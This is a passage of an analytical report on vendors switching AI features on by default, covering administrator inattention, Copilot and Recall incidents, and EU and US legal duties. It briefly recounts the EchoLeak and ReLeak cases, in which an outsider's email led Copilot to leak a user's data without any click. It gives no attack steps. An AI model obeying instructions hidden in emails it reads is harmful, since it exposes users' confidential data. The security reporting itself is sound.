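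Some of the difference may come from how the researchers counted. In their WordPerfect study, Page and colleagues included changes to a row of on-screen buttons, which 77% of participants had made, whereas Spool looked only at a settings file. But 86% of the WordPerfect users had also changed their general preferences, so the counting method can't explain the whole difference. Spool's account is less well documented, a short recollection without published data, so his figure of 5% is a poor basis for saying that users never change defaults.

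The WordPerfect users changed things that were easy to reach and helped with their daily work. Those who used the program most changed the most, and only 4% customised the pull-down menus. If that holds for AI, employees will deal with a summary that pushes their email down the screen sooner than they will change where a model processes their spreadsheets. Once a user has collapsed a summary, it is no longer a reason to look for the switch that turns summaries off.

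### Whether administrators are different

It is reasonable to expect administrators to do better than consumers, because managing settings is part of their job, vendors send them notices, and many have the technical background of Spool's exceptions. Some of the complaints about Microsoft's automatic Copilot installations came from people who had noticed the setting and wanted it changed.

But administrators also have far more settings to manage. In *Hey, You Have Given Me Too Many Knobs!*, Xu, Jin and colleagues describe system software with hundreds of settings that is daunting to configure. They studied the settings of thousands of customers of a commercial storage system and concluded that its maker could remove 51.9% of the settings with little effect on existing customers, which suggests that few customers depended on changing them. Leaving a well-chosen technical value alone is often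 sensible, since the administrator may lose nothing by it, but this is harder to justify for a setting that sends documents to another company.

Many administrators are not specialists. *An HCI View of Configuration Problems* (2016) notes that cloud computing and free software have brought in administrators with limited expertise and little interest in managing systems. At the surveying firm, the administrator might be the office manager, who set up the email accounts and still looks after them.

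Administrators also choose for other people. An office manager who turns off an AI note-taker may get complaints from colleagues who liked it. If she leaves it on and it records something it shouldn't have, she can say that the vendor recommended the setting. She therefore has more reason to keep the default than a consumer does, although nobody appears to have tested how much this matters.

The closest evidence on organisations comes from *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026), a study of how websites refuse to let AI companies train models on their content. Most do so through robots.txt, a file that lists which pages automated programs may collect. Software companies often write this file for their customers. In October 2026, Lawenda checked about 3.4 million websites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany, and compared their files with the software companies'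 standard versions to work out who had made the choice.

| Vendor | Setting that refuses AI training | Share of the vendor's sites with the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell, online shops in Poland | On by default | 95.2% |
| Shoptet, online shops in the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Hungary | On by default | 60.3% to 67.0% |
| Cloudflare, a network that delivers websites | Off by default | 0.32% to 2.09% |
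| Squarespace, a website builder | Off by default | 0.19% |

Archived copies of 25 Shoptet shops show that a line refusing AI training appeared on 23 of them between August and September. Thousands of shops apparently began refusing within a few weeks because Shoptet had updated its software. In the Czech Republic, vendors' defaults accounted for 78% of all refusals.

These gaps are much larger than the 34-point gap in the search experiment. If the vendors' customers were otherwise alike, the share of site owners who never look would be between 58% and 95% under the model. They are not alike, since a shop in Prague and a Cloudflare customer may want different things. About a third of Shoptet's shops also lacked the refusal, and no one can tell from the files whether their owners had removed it. Lawenda treats the results as associations, not as proof that the defaults caused the difference.

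Most of these owners are also not paid administrators. Many are probably shopkeepers who quickly built their own sites. Popular websites, which are more likely to have professional staff, refused AI training between 3.6 and 13 times as often as other sites in the same country. This is consistent with larger organisations checking their settings more, but popular sites may also have more valuable content and stronger reasons to refuse. Lawenda did not ask owners whether they knew about the setting.

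It also matters whether a default restricts AI or gives it more access. The shop companies' setting keeps other firms' AI away from their customers' content, so an owner who discovers it may have little reason to object. The defaults at GitHub, Microsoft and Google give AI more access to customers' data. Organisations might examine those more closely, though the website study can't show whether they do.

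Employers' choices about pensions offer another comparison. Choukhmane has documented that the share of American plans with automatic enrolment rose from almost zero to 40%, and that federal "safe-harbour" rules increasingly influenced plan design. Under these rules, an employer that offers a plan of an approved type gets simpler legal treatment. Firms, like employees, seem to be drawn to an option that an authority has marked as acceptable. But a firm has to act to adopt a safe-harbour plan, so this is evidence of the influence of endorsement, not of inattention.

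No study has given similar organisations different defaults for the same AI feature and tracked what their administrators did. Vendors are well placed to run one. Google turned its automatic note-taker on for Business customers and left it off for Enterprise customers, and Microsoft gave some European tenants a different default for Claude depending on when they were set up. Both companies presumably know how many customers changed the setting. The comparison between Google's plans would be weak because the customers differ in size and staff, but companies that joined Microsoft 365 a few weeks apart should be similar.

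Even those records would not show whether an administrator considered a setting and left it alone or never saw it. A vendor could learn more by asking a random sample of administrators to choose before a feature starts, then comparing their answers with the settings of administrators it didn't ask. GitHub, Google and Microsoft do not appear to have published anything like this.

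## What has gone wrong, and whether a decision would have prevented it

Several well-known episodes only partly support the view that switching AI features on by default is to blame when they go wrong. Two faults in Microsoft 365 Copilot mainly concerned a version that customers had paid for. Microsoft made Windows Recall opt-in before releasing it to the public, and the European Parliament switched off AI features on its devices without reporting any leak. In each case, a deliberate review might have found the problem, limited how many people it reached or sped up the response, but it might also have changed nothing.

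### Confidential emails in Copilot's answers

Companies that use Microsoft 365 can attach a *sensitivity label*, such as "Confidential", to an email or document and set a *data loss prevention (DLP) policy* to keep anything with that label out of Copilot's answers. In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarised labelled emails anyway if they were in the user's Sent Items or Drafts folder. Microsoft blamed a "code issue", according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026).

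Customers first reported the fault on 21 January, but Microsoft did not log it until 3 February. It then found the cause and began deploying a patch within three hours, according to The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore*. In its first alert, Microsoft said only that Copilot was "improperly summarizing email messages", and few people noticed the alert until the news site BleepingComputer reported the fault two weeks later. By 20 February the fix had reached most affected customers. TechInformed found that the public copies of Microsoft's notices did not give the number of organisations or emails involved, or the date the defect first appeared.

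Microsoft told The Stack that Copilot had returned only emails the user had written, so nobody saw anything they weren't already allowed to see. Copilot might have given a partner at the Leeds accountancy firm a summary of her own email about a client's tax investigation, but it would not have given one to her trainee. It would still have processed the email against the firm's instructions, which would matter if the firm had promised the client that AI would not process it.

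Customers had probably bought the feature. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* places the fault in the "work tab" of Copilot Chat, which Microsoft says appears only for people with the paid Copilot licence. At the Leeds firm, those are the 40 people for whom somebody had decided to buy a licence.

A change in the same weeks makes this less certain. On 20 January, the day before the first reports, Microsoft began letting Copilot Chat in Outlook draw on the whole inbox and calendar of users without the paid licence. It had previously worked on one email thread at a time for these users. Microsoft told administrators they did not need to do anything. The firm's other 260 employees could therefore get an AI that read their inboxes without anyone at the firm choosing it.

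There is no published evidence that the change caused the fault, or that the fault affected people without a paid licence. The timing suggests a link, but Microsoft was introducing the change over several weeks, so few customers are likely to have had it by 21 January.

### EchoLeak

Copilot reads a user's emails to answer her questions, and some of those emails come from strangers. Aim Labs, a group of security researchers, found that an outsider could send an email that made Copilot leak data without the recipient clicking on anything. According to Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, the data at risk included the user's chat history with Copilot and any files it had fetched for her.

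The researchers told Microsoft about the vulnerability, now listed as CVE-2025-32711, in January 2025. Microsoft finished the patch in May, and the details became public on 11 June. According to heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*, a co-founder of the researchers' company thought this was slow, though Microsoft may have needed time to find the right people to fix a new kind of vulnerability. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft said that no customers had been affected, and the public record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists no exploitation.

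Customers had bought this product too, since Microsoft sold access to work data through a separate $30 licence. But Aim Labs wrote that Copilot's default configuration had very likely put most organisations at risk. The Leeds firm had decided to buy Copilot for 40 people but had probably never considered whether Copilot should read emails from strangers.

It is unclear whether customers could have changed this. Aim Labs' page says organisations can configure Copilot to ignore outside emails, but its technical report, Aim Labs (2025), says that no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack, as far as the researchers knew. The report is probably more accurate for early 2025. *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (Asböck, 2026) describes a setting that makes Copilot ignore outside emails as new in August 2026, when it was still in preview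 and off by default.

In December 2026, researchers at Cato AI Labs described three more vulnerabilities of this kind, which they called ReLeak. Microsoft had fixed them between 17 September and 15 November, according to *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026). Cato knows of no real attacks, although the headline of *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) calls ReLeak a "campaign". ReLeak also began with an email, so the new setting might have reduced the risk for customers who turned it on, but nobody appears to have tested this.

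### Windows Recall

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 as a feature of its new Copilot+ PCs. Recall regularly takes screenshots and stores them on the computer, so that the user can search for something she saw earlier. Microsoft originally planned to turn it on by default, according to a press report that Siegler quotes.

Security researchers examined Recall before its release. *Microsoft is reworking Recall after researchers point out its security problems* reports that someone without administrator rights could access the screenshots of every user on a PC, and that Recall did little or nothing to remove sensitive information from them.

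On 7 June, Microsoft said Recall would be off unless the user turned it on while setting up the computer. In its *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024), the company also promised to keep the screenshots encrypted until the user proved her identity. On 13 June, five days before the planned launch, it postponed the general release and said it would first offer Recall to members of the Windows Insider Program, who volunteer to test unfinished software. Recall is the clearest example here of a plan to switch AI on by default, but Microsoft never released it to the public in that form.

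Microsoft gave the new choice to the individual user. An administrator could stop staff from saving screenshots on work computers, but could not turn Recall on for them. This protects an employee whose employer would like a record of her screen. Under the June 2024 plan, though, the organisation would not have had to decide whether to deploy Recall. If the administrator did nothing, any employee with a suitable PC could have started storing pictures of clients' records. Microsoft changed this before release. According to its documentation, Recall is disabled and removed by default on devices that an organisation manages, so an administrator has to allow it before employees can choose to save screenshots.

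### The European Parliament's devices

On 16 February 2026, the European Parliament told its members that it had disabled "built-in artificial intelligence features" on their work tablets, according to the extract in Slashdot's *EU Parliament Blocks AI Features Over Cyber, Privacy Fears*. Computing's *European Parliament switches off AI features over data fears* reports that the measure was temporary and also covered laptops. The features included writing assistants, according to The Next Web's *The European Parliament pulls back AI from its own devices* (2026).

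The Parliament's support desk explained the decision in an email quoted in Politico's *EU Parliament blocks AI tools over cyber, privacy fears*. Some features sent data to outside computers for tasks the device could have done itself. The desk was still working out how much data the companies received, and thought it safer to keep the features off until it knew.

The features came with the devices, so the Parliament had probably not bought them separately. It declined to say which ones it had disabled, so outsiders can't tell whether they ran by default or only when someone pressed a button. It also did not report that any data had reached the wrong people.

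The Parliament was assessing the features after they had arrived, so disabling them could protect documents only from then on.

### Which problems a review could have found

The table applies the same test to each episode, and to an assistant that finds files an organisation has shared too widely.

| Problem | How customers got the AI | Could a review have found it? | Could a review have limited its reach? | Could an owner have sped up the response? |
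|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot summarised confidential emails | Mainly by buying licences | Only by testing a labelled email while the fault existed | Yes, by giving fewer people access | Perhaps, by acting on the alert of 3 February |
| EchoLeak | By buying licences | Almost certainly not | Yes, by giving fewer people access | No, because only Microsoft could fix it |
| Recall, as first planned | With a new PC, on by default | Yes | Yes, by disabling it | Microsoft changed it before general release |
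| The Parliament's built-in features | With the device; default unknown | Yes, though the Parliament was still assessing the data flows | Yes, and an earlier review would have protected more data | Yes, by disabling them sooner |
| An assistant finds files shared too widely | By purchase or by default | Yes | Yes, by correcting permissions first | Yes, by removing access to the files |

A customer could hardly have found EchoLeak. The Leeds firm could have asked Microsoft about security, read its documentation and run a careful trial, and Copilot would have behaved normally throughout. For ReLeak, the documentation could even have falsely reassured customers. AIAIAI.FYI notes that Microsoft had documented a block on outgoing traffic that didn't hold.

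The confidential-email fault was much easier to detect. The writer for Office 365 for IT Pros sent a message labelled "Confidential" about an invented Project Bunny, then asked Copilot about it. Microsoft had already fixed the fault in his tenant, so Copilot correctly replied that it had found a reference but couldn't disclose the contents. An office manager could run the same test in a few minutes, and the writer wondered why Microsoft hadn't caught something so simple in its own testing.

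Testing Copilot could have revealed the fault only while it was present. Nobody outside Microsoft knows whether the fault had always existed or arrived with an update in January. If it arrived in January, a company that tested Copilot thoroughly in November would not have found it. The company would have had to repeat the test regularly, which a single decision to deploy doesn't guarantee.

The fault that let Copilot summarise confidential emails broke a protection that only careful organisations had, because it depended on labelling emails and setting a policy for Copilot. At a company that had done neither, Copilot could summarise confidential emails with or without the fault, and would have been working as designed. The incident is therefore a poor example of inadequate preparation, though TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* presents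 it as one, citing a World Economic Forum report which found that roughly a third of organisations have no process for checking the security of AI before deployment.

Recall's problems were easier to foresee. Finding the unprotected screenshots took some technical skill, but a manager at the accountancy firm didn't need any to ask whether the firm wanted to store pictures of clients' tax returns on its computers. If it didn't, the firm could have refused Recall even if Microsoft had secured the screenshots perfectly.

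Oversharing is also foreseeable. Like Gemini with the surveying firm's salary spreadsheet, Copilot can find files that employees have permission to see but nobody meant them to see. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) reports that Microsoft calls this one of the most common risks when companies introduce Copilot, and publishes a guide to dealing with it.

Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity sells monitoring for AI agents, told John that he had seen many cases of agents revealing important information to employees who should not have had access to it, but he did not say how many.

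A firm can look for this problem before it gives anyone an assistant. The administrator can log in with an ordinary employee's account, search for words such as "salary" and "redundancy", and correct the permissions on whatever she finds. Companies with Copilot licences can also hide whole SharePoint sites from Copilot while they do this.

Some evidence suggests that organisations hold back when they can decide whether to deploy. *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) reports a CoreView survey of security leaders, two-thirds of whom said their organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot because it might expose confidential data. CoreView sells software for managing Microsoft 365, so it benefits from such worries. The survey also doesn't show whether the delays prevented any leaks, which would depend on whether companies used the time to correct their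 permissions.

Still, these organisations could delay Copilot because they had to introduce it themselves. Holding back licences would not have stopped Microsoft from giving unlicensed users wider inbox access in January. To prevent that, an administrator had to notice the change and restrict Copilot Chat in Outlook.

### Limiting the damage from a fault nobody can see

A decision to deploy can limit the harm from a fault that no review would have found. Because the Leeds firm had bought only 40 licences, EchoLeak threatened the data that 40 people could reach through Copilot, rather than the data of all 300. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because the firm probably gave its first licences to partners, who can open the most sensitive files. Starting with a trial for 15 junior staff would have put much less at risk.

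A named owner would have been of limited help in the response. Microsoft knew about EchoLeak for months before customers did, and had fixed it by the time they could read about it. With the confidential emails, an owner who read the alert of 3 February could have suspended Copilot Chat until the patch arrived, but only if she recognised the problem from Microsoft's vague description. An Office 365 for IT Pros writer who follows these products professionally learned of the fault from a reader's comment, even though Microsoft's notice listed his own tenant as affected.

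### What the default adds

Switching a feature on by default can expose more organisations to a fault, though it doesn't create the fault. In the earlier model of 1,000 firms, a vulnerability in the meeting summariser would affect 340 more firms if the feature was on by default than if it was off. The administrators of those 340 firms never looked at the setting, so they are the least likely to realise that a security alert concerns them. The model is only illustrative, and no one appears to have measured how many organisations a default has exposed to a real fault. The 15 million paid Copilot seats that Office 365 for IT Pros mentions don't measure this, because customers chose to buy them.

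Central decisions can have a similar effect on the organisations below them. Many bodies in Britain's National Health Service share one Microsoft tenant, and *Introduction to M365 Copilot Chat* told staff that Copilot Chat was now enabled for all its users. Somebody may have considered this carefully for the whole service, but an individual hospital could receive the feature without deciding to deploy it. The announcement described a chat that used web data and uploaded files, which carries less risk than one that searches users' inboxes.

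Staff may not know whom to ask about an AI feature that was switched on by default. In *Copilot has arrived in the NHS*, Flashman describes a patient safety manager who panicked on discovering that Copilot could see confidential files. The manager had received little guidance on what was safe or permitted, and responses to the story suggested that NHS trusts had introduced Copilot inconsistently. This is one person's account, and it doesn't establish that the manager got Copilot by default. There seem to be no figures on how often AI features lack a named owner, or whether this is more common when they are on by default.

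Defaults also make it harder to keep an accurate list of the AI an organisation uses. Suppose the Leeds firm's IT manager wants to record what Copilot Chat can do for the 260 people without a paid licence. According to Microsoft's support page, it uses web data and can't draw on work content by itself, but according to the company's notice to administrators, it can draw on the whole inbox in Outlook. An IT manager who relied on the support page would leave out inbox access, the most important kind of access to record.

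She would also have to keep correcting the list. From 15 April, Microsoft removed Copilot from Word, Excel, PowerPoint and OneNote for people without the paid licence, but Copilot kept its access to their inboxes and calendars, according to Purdue IT's *Microsoft removes in-app Copilot Chat features for non-licensed users*. An entry that was accurate in December would have been wrong by February and, if she had corrected it then, wrong again by May.

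Nobody appears to have measured how many AI features are missing from organisations' lists because a vendor switched them on. An auditor could find out by comparing each organisation's list with the features active in its tenant, then checking whether an administrator had chosen each missing feature.

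## Where the law places its duties

An organisation that doesn't know which AI features it has may not know which legal duties it has. Some duties begin when a company releases a model, some when an organisation uses an AI system, and a few depend on the default a vendor chooses for a setting. A vendor that switches on a feature for its customers can trigger some of these duties and bypass others.

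Under the EU's AI Act, a *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name, while a *deployer* uses it. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a *controller* decides why and how to process personal data, and a *processor* handles the data for the controller. The vendor of an office assistant is normally its provider and a processor, while the customer is normally the deployer and the controller.

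| Rule | What triggers it | Who must act | Applies from | Can it reach a feature that is merely switched on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, provider duties for high-risk systems | Release in the EU | Provider | 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment | Yes, if the system is high-risk |
| AI Act, Article 4 (AI literacy) | Providing or using any AI system | Provider and deployer | February 2025; amended July 2026 | Yes, once staff use it |
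| AI Act, Articles 26 and 27 | Use of a high-risk system | Deployer | 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment | Possibly, depending on how the vendor markets it |
| GDPR, Article 35 | Processing likely to put people at high risk | Controller | May 2018 | Yes, if it processes such data unasked |
| US memo M-25-22 | A federal purchase or renewal | Federal agency | End of September 2025 | Often not |
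| GDPR, Article 25(2) | Processing of personal data | Controller | May 2018 | Yes, but the duty falls on the customer |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Sale of a digital product | Manufacturer | 11 December 2027 | Yes, but only on security |
| UK password rules | Sale of a connected consumer device | Mainly the manufacturer | April 2024 | No |

### Rules about release

American policy on the most powerful models focuses on the companies that build them. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Under the accord, six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026). The six include Google but not Microsoft.

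*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three bills still before Congress. The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before an advanced model's release.

Neither account mentions a rule about whether a model is on or off by default when customers receive it. If the MONITOR Act passed, GitHub could still enable a model the day after a regulator approved it, for every company that had left the default policy unchanged. The SAFE AI Act might affect defaults indirectly, because it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Developers might then hesitate to let vendors switch on an agent for customers who had never looked at it.

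The AI Act also requires providers to decide whether a system is high-risk before putting it on the EU market, even if nobody is using it yet. High-risk systems include those intended for certain sensitive purposes, such as recruitment or credit scoring. Their providers will have to assess them against the Act's requirements, document them and mark them as compliant before release.

### Using an AI system under the AI Act

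The AI Act defines a deployer by its use of a system "under its authority", without mentioning a decision or a purchase. A company whose staff read AI summaries in the company's own email system is therefore probably a deployer, even if nobody there approved them. If the vendor has only added a button and no one has pressed it, the company is not yet using the system.

A deployer of an ordinary AI system has few duties. One comes from Article 4, which covers all AI systems and originally required providers and deployers to ensure, as best they could, that their staff had enough AI literacy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) weakened this duty in July 2026, partly because of the burden on small firms. Deployers must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. A general course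 on AI might satisfy the new Article 4 even if it doesn't cover a newly added assistant.

Deployers of high-risk systems have many more duties. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the amended text of Article 26, which requires them to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, and keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. Employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. Deployers must also tell people when a system of a kind listed in the Act's Annex III helps make decisions about them.

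Article 27 also requires some organisations to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights, such as freedom from discrimination. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must describe how they will use the system, whom it may affect and what they will do if something goes wrong, then send the results to the authority that supervises the market. The 2026 amendments let them reuse relevant parts of a GDPR assessment.

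Article 27 comes closest to requiring a deployment decision, because it requires the organisation to complete the assessment "prior to deploying" the system and applies to the first use. But an organisation could complete the assessment and still deploy a poor system.

Articles 26 and 27 were due to apply from August 2026. The amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in Annex III, including recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason was that the technical standards were late. By October 2026, only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had appeared, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline.

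Systems already on the market before the cut-off date come under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A cloud software vendor that releases an assistant in 2026 and redesigns it in 2028 could therefore bring its customers under Article 26, even if they did nothing and didn't know about the redesign.

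### Assessment before processing under the GDPR

The GDPR has applied since 2018, whether or not software uses AI. Under Article 35, a controller must assess the likely effects on people before starting any processing that is likely to pose a high risk to their rights and freedoms. The controller must describe the processing and its purpose, evaluate whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and how it will address them. If a high risk remains, the controller must consult the data protection authority before going ahead.

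The European Commission has also proposed amending the GDPR. The proposal was still going through the legislative process in July 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

Article 35 can apply to an AI feature as soon as the vendor switches it on. Suppose an assistant starts summarising every email that a hospital's staff receive, including emails about patients. The hospital probably needed an assessment before the first summary. If the assistant only offers a button, the processing starts when an employee presses it. A careful hospital would still carry out the assessment before the button appears, because after that any employee who can see it can start the processing.

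Under the GDPR, a vendor that acts as a processor and has general permission to use subprocessors must tell the controller about any new one and give it a chance to object. Companies that followed Microsoft's subprocessor list could therefore learn that Anthropic would handle their data. But the duty applies to new subprocessors rather than new AI, so a vendor that runs a new model on its own computers may have nothing to announce.

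### Decisions and purchases in American guidance

The US has no general federal law like the AI Act, but its official guidance describes the deployment decision in more detail. NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework describes two decisions. An organisation first decides whether to go ahead at all, once it has studied the setting in which it would use the system, including the people the system might affect. After measuring the risks, it then decides whether to deploy the system.

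A company that follows the framework may never reach either decision if the AI arrives in an update. The company could still catch the feature through other parts of the framework, which call for an inventory of AI systems, regular monitoring of AI from outside suppliers, and a way to deactivate a system. These measures work only if someone continually looks for new features.

For federal agencies, the rules depend partly on what counts as an AI system. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), the memo on buying AI also known as M-25-22, exempts some common commercial products. To identify them, agencies consider whether a product is widely available to the public, rather than specialised or customised for government, and whether it has substantial purposes other than AI. A word processor that an agency uses mainly for its AI would probably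 not be exempt.

An office suite can cross this line without a new purchase. An agency might buy a word processor in 2024 to write letters, and by 2027 its staff might use it mostly to have AI draft them. The memo doesn't specify when the agency should ask the questions again. But it does apply to options to renew or extend a contract that an agency exercises from the end of September 2025, so a renewal is at least an occasion to check.

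Vought says the memo is mainly about the "deliberate acquisition" of AI, and separately warns agencies about contractors that use AI unexpectedly. The clause on notice of new features is weaker than the rules on purchases, because agencies only have to consider asking for such notice, and only where relevant.

M-25-21, the companion memo on agencies' use of AI, has the same exclusion, according to *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*. The memo also has stricter rules for "high-impact" AI, whose output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as someone's access to employment. An agency must test such AI and assess its impact before using it, although National Law Review notes that waivers are possible.

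The two definitions can conflict. If a federal manager ranked job applicants with an exempt word processor, the use would look high-impact but the product would not count as an AI system. The better reading is probably that the memo still applies, because the definition of high-impact AI concerns what people do with the output, and a ranking affects applicants in the same way whichever program produces it. An agency could argue, however, that the memo doesn't apply because the product is exempt.

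### Rules about the vendor's setting

Article 25(2) of the GDPR, called "data protection by default", requires a controller to process, by default, only the personal data necessary for each specific purpose. The duty limits how much data the controller collects, what it does with that data, how long it keeps it and who can see it, but does not ban vendors from switching AI on.

Article 25 of the GDPR places the duty of data protection by design and by default on the controller, which for office software is the customer. In the regulation's preamble, legislators only encouraged product makers to consider data protection in their designs. Under 2020 guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, a controller using ready-made software should assess the product's risks and switch off any functions that have no legal basis or don't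 fit the purposes of its processing.

If a vendor turns on summaries for a company that doesn't need them, the company may have to turn them off. The rule applies even to a feature that is merely switched on, provided that it processes personal data. But the company has to notice the feature before it can switch it off, and inattentive administrators don't notice it.

A processor may process personal data only on the controller's documented instructions, but the contract can define what counts as an instruction. Microsoft's Data Protection Addendum, for example, includes the product documentation and the customer's use and configuration of features. A vendor with such a contract can argue that a customer that leaves a new AI feature on has instructed the vendor to process the data. The argument is weak when nobody has seen the setting, because it treats inattention as an instruction, but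 no European court appears to have ruled on it for an AI feature.

As adopted in 2024, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to supply products with a "secure by default configuration" from 11 December 2027. They must also limit the ways an attacker could reach the product. The only exception to the secure default is for tailor-made products, where the manufacturer and a business customer can agree otherwise.

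A manufacturer can break this rule through its default settings alone, before any customer has used the product. The rule might have affected how Copilot handles emails from strangers. Microsoft's new setting that makes Copilot ignore such emails was off by default in preview, and a regulator could reasonably ask whether a secure configuration would have it on. But the rule covers only security. A manufacturer could comply with an AI feature that resists every known attack but still summarises correspondence the customer never wanted AI to read.

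The Cyber Resilience Act also has gaps for office software. It covers programs that people install and the remote processing those programs need, so it would cover the desktop version of Excel. It generally doesn't cover services that people use only through a website. For products sold before December 2027, the main requirements apply only if the manufacturer later modifies them substantially. Adding an AI assistant could well count as a substantial modification, since legislators noted in the preamble that new features typically give attackers more to attack.

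Under the 2026 amendments to the AI Act, a high-risk AI system that meets the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. For these systems, a secure default could become part of complying with both laws.

Britain regulates one default precisely. Since 29 April 2024, manufacturers of connected consumer devices, such as cameras and smart speakers, may not give every unit the same password. Each device must have its own password or require the user to set one. An inspector can check compliance by comparing two new cameras. The rules don't apply to AI features in office software, and they exclude most laptops and desktop computers, but they show how specific a law on defaults can be.

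### A manager ranks job applicants

A hypothetical transport company in Lyon has 400 staff. In March 2027 the vendor of its office suite adds an AI assistant and switches it on for every customer. The administrator doesn't read the notice. Two weeks later a depot manager has 80 applications for a dispatcher's job. She asks the assistant to put the applicants' qualifications and experience into a table, which saves her an afternoon. Then she asks it which five are best and invites those five to interviews.

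The AI Act treats her two requests very differently, even though they come a minute apart. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, are not binding but are the most detailed official account of the rules. Under them, converting applications into another format or sorting degrees into standard categories can count as preparatory work, which is exempt. Ranking candidates is high-risk even if a recruiter can override the ranking, because human involvement can't change a system's intended purpose.

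A tool that helps the manager write the advertisement can lose its exemption just as easily. If it drafts a job description from qualifications she has already chosen, it performs a narrow task and is exempt. If it is also meant to determine which qualifications the job needs, the European Commission treats it as high-risk, because those qualifications affect who can get the job.

The classification depends on what the provider intended the system for, not on what the manager did with it. Vendors advertise office assistants for almost everything. Under the draft, an assistant presented as broadly useful counts as high-risk unless its vendor consistently excludes high-risk uses. Forbidding recruitment in the terms of service would not be enough if the vendor's advertisements showed someone sorting CVs.

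DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) describes this as a presumption against broadly marketed assistants, one that vendors may find hard to rebut. If the final guidelines keep the rule, the vendor would have the provider's duties and the Lyon company the deployer's duties under Article 26.

Read literally, the rule would also cover a company that never ranks anyone and uses the same assistant only to summarise meetings, because actual use doesn't affect whether the system is classified as high-risk. If the vendor switched the assistant on for thousands of customers, each could then acquire Article 26 duties as soon as someone there used it. The Commission may not have intended this, and a court might confine the duties to high-risk uses, but the draft's general principles don't clearly rule out this reading.

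The Lyon company is worse off if the vendor clearly excludes recruitment in all its materials. Under Article 25, a deployer that changes a system's intended purpose and so makes it high-risk becomes its provider. The company would have to set up a quality management system, write technical documentation, assess the assistant against the Act's requirements and mark it as compliant before using it. The vendor would normally have to help with documents and technical access, but not if it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

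It would be strange if a transport company became as responsible for an AI system as its builder because a depot manager typed one question. A single request might instead count as misuse, which the Act distinguishes from an intended purpose. The case for treating the company as a provider would be stronger if it made the ranking part of its normal recruitment. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on when customers become providers, which may settle the question.

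In March 2027, none of these high-risk duties would apply yet. The GDPR would already apply in full.

| Event | Duties in March 2027 | Additional duties if it happened in March 2028 | Who would be likely to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor switches the assistant on | GDPR: switch off unnecessary processing and, if it runs unasked and the risk is high, assess it beforehand | None from the switch alone | The administrator, if he reads the notice |
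| Staff begin using it | AI Act: support their AI literacy | Possibly Article 26, if the vendor's marketing makes the assistant high-risk | Colleagues, but not necessarily anyone responsible for training |
| The manager asks for a table | GDPR: use only relevant data, for a lawful purpose | The same possibility | The manager |
| The manager asks for the best five | GDPR: assess the effects beforehand; possibly the limits on automated decisions | Article 26, or a provider's duties | The manager, who sees only a useful answer |
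| She rejects the other 75 | GDPR: tell applicants how the company uses their data | Article 26: tell them about the high-risk AI | A rejected applicant who asks |

(The last column of duties assumes that the assistant is new enough, or has changed enough, to come under the high-risk rules.)

The French data protection authority, the CNIL, publishes a list of processing that always needs a GDPR assessment. The list includes profiling people for human resources purposes, for example with selection algorithms in recruitment. The company should therefore have carried out an assessment before the manager's second request. But the person who would do this, usually the data protection officer or someone in the legal department, had no reason to expect the request.

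The manager may also have broken Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions that significantly affect people and are based solely on automated processing. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score could itself be such a decision if a lender drew strongly on it. A manager who invites the top five applicants without reading the other 75 applications relies on the ranking at least as heavily.

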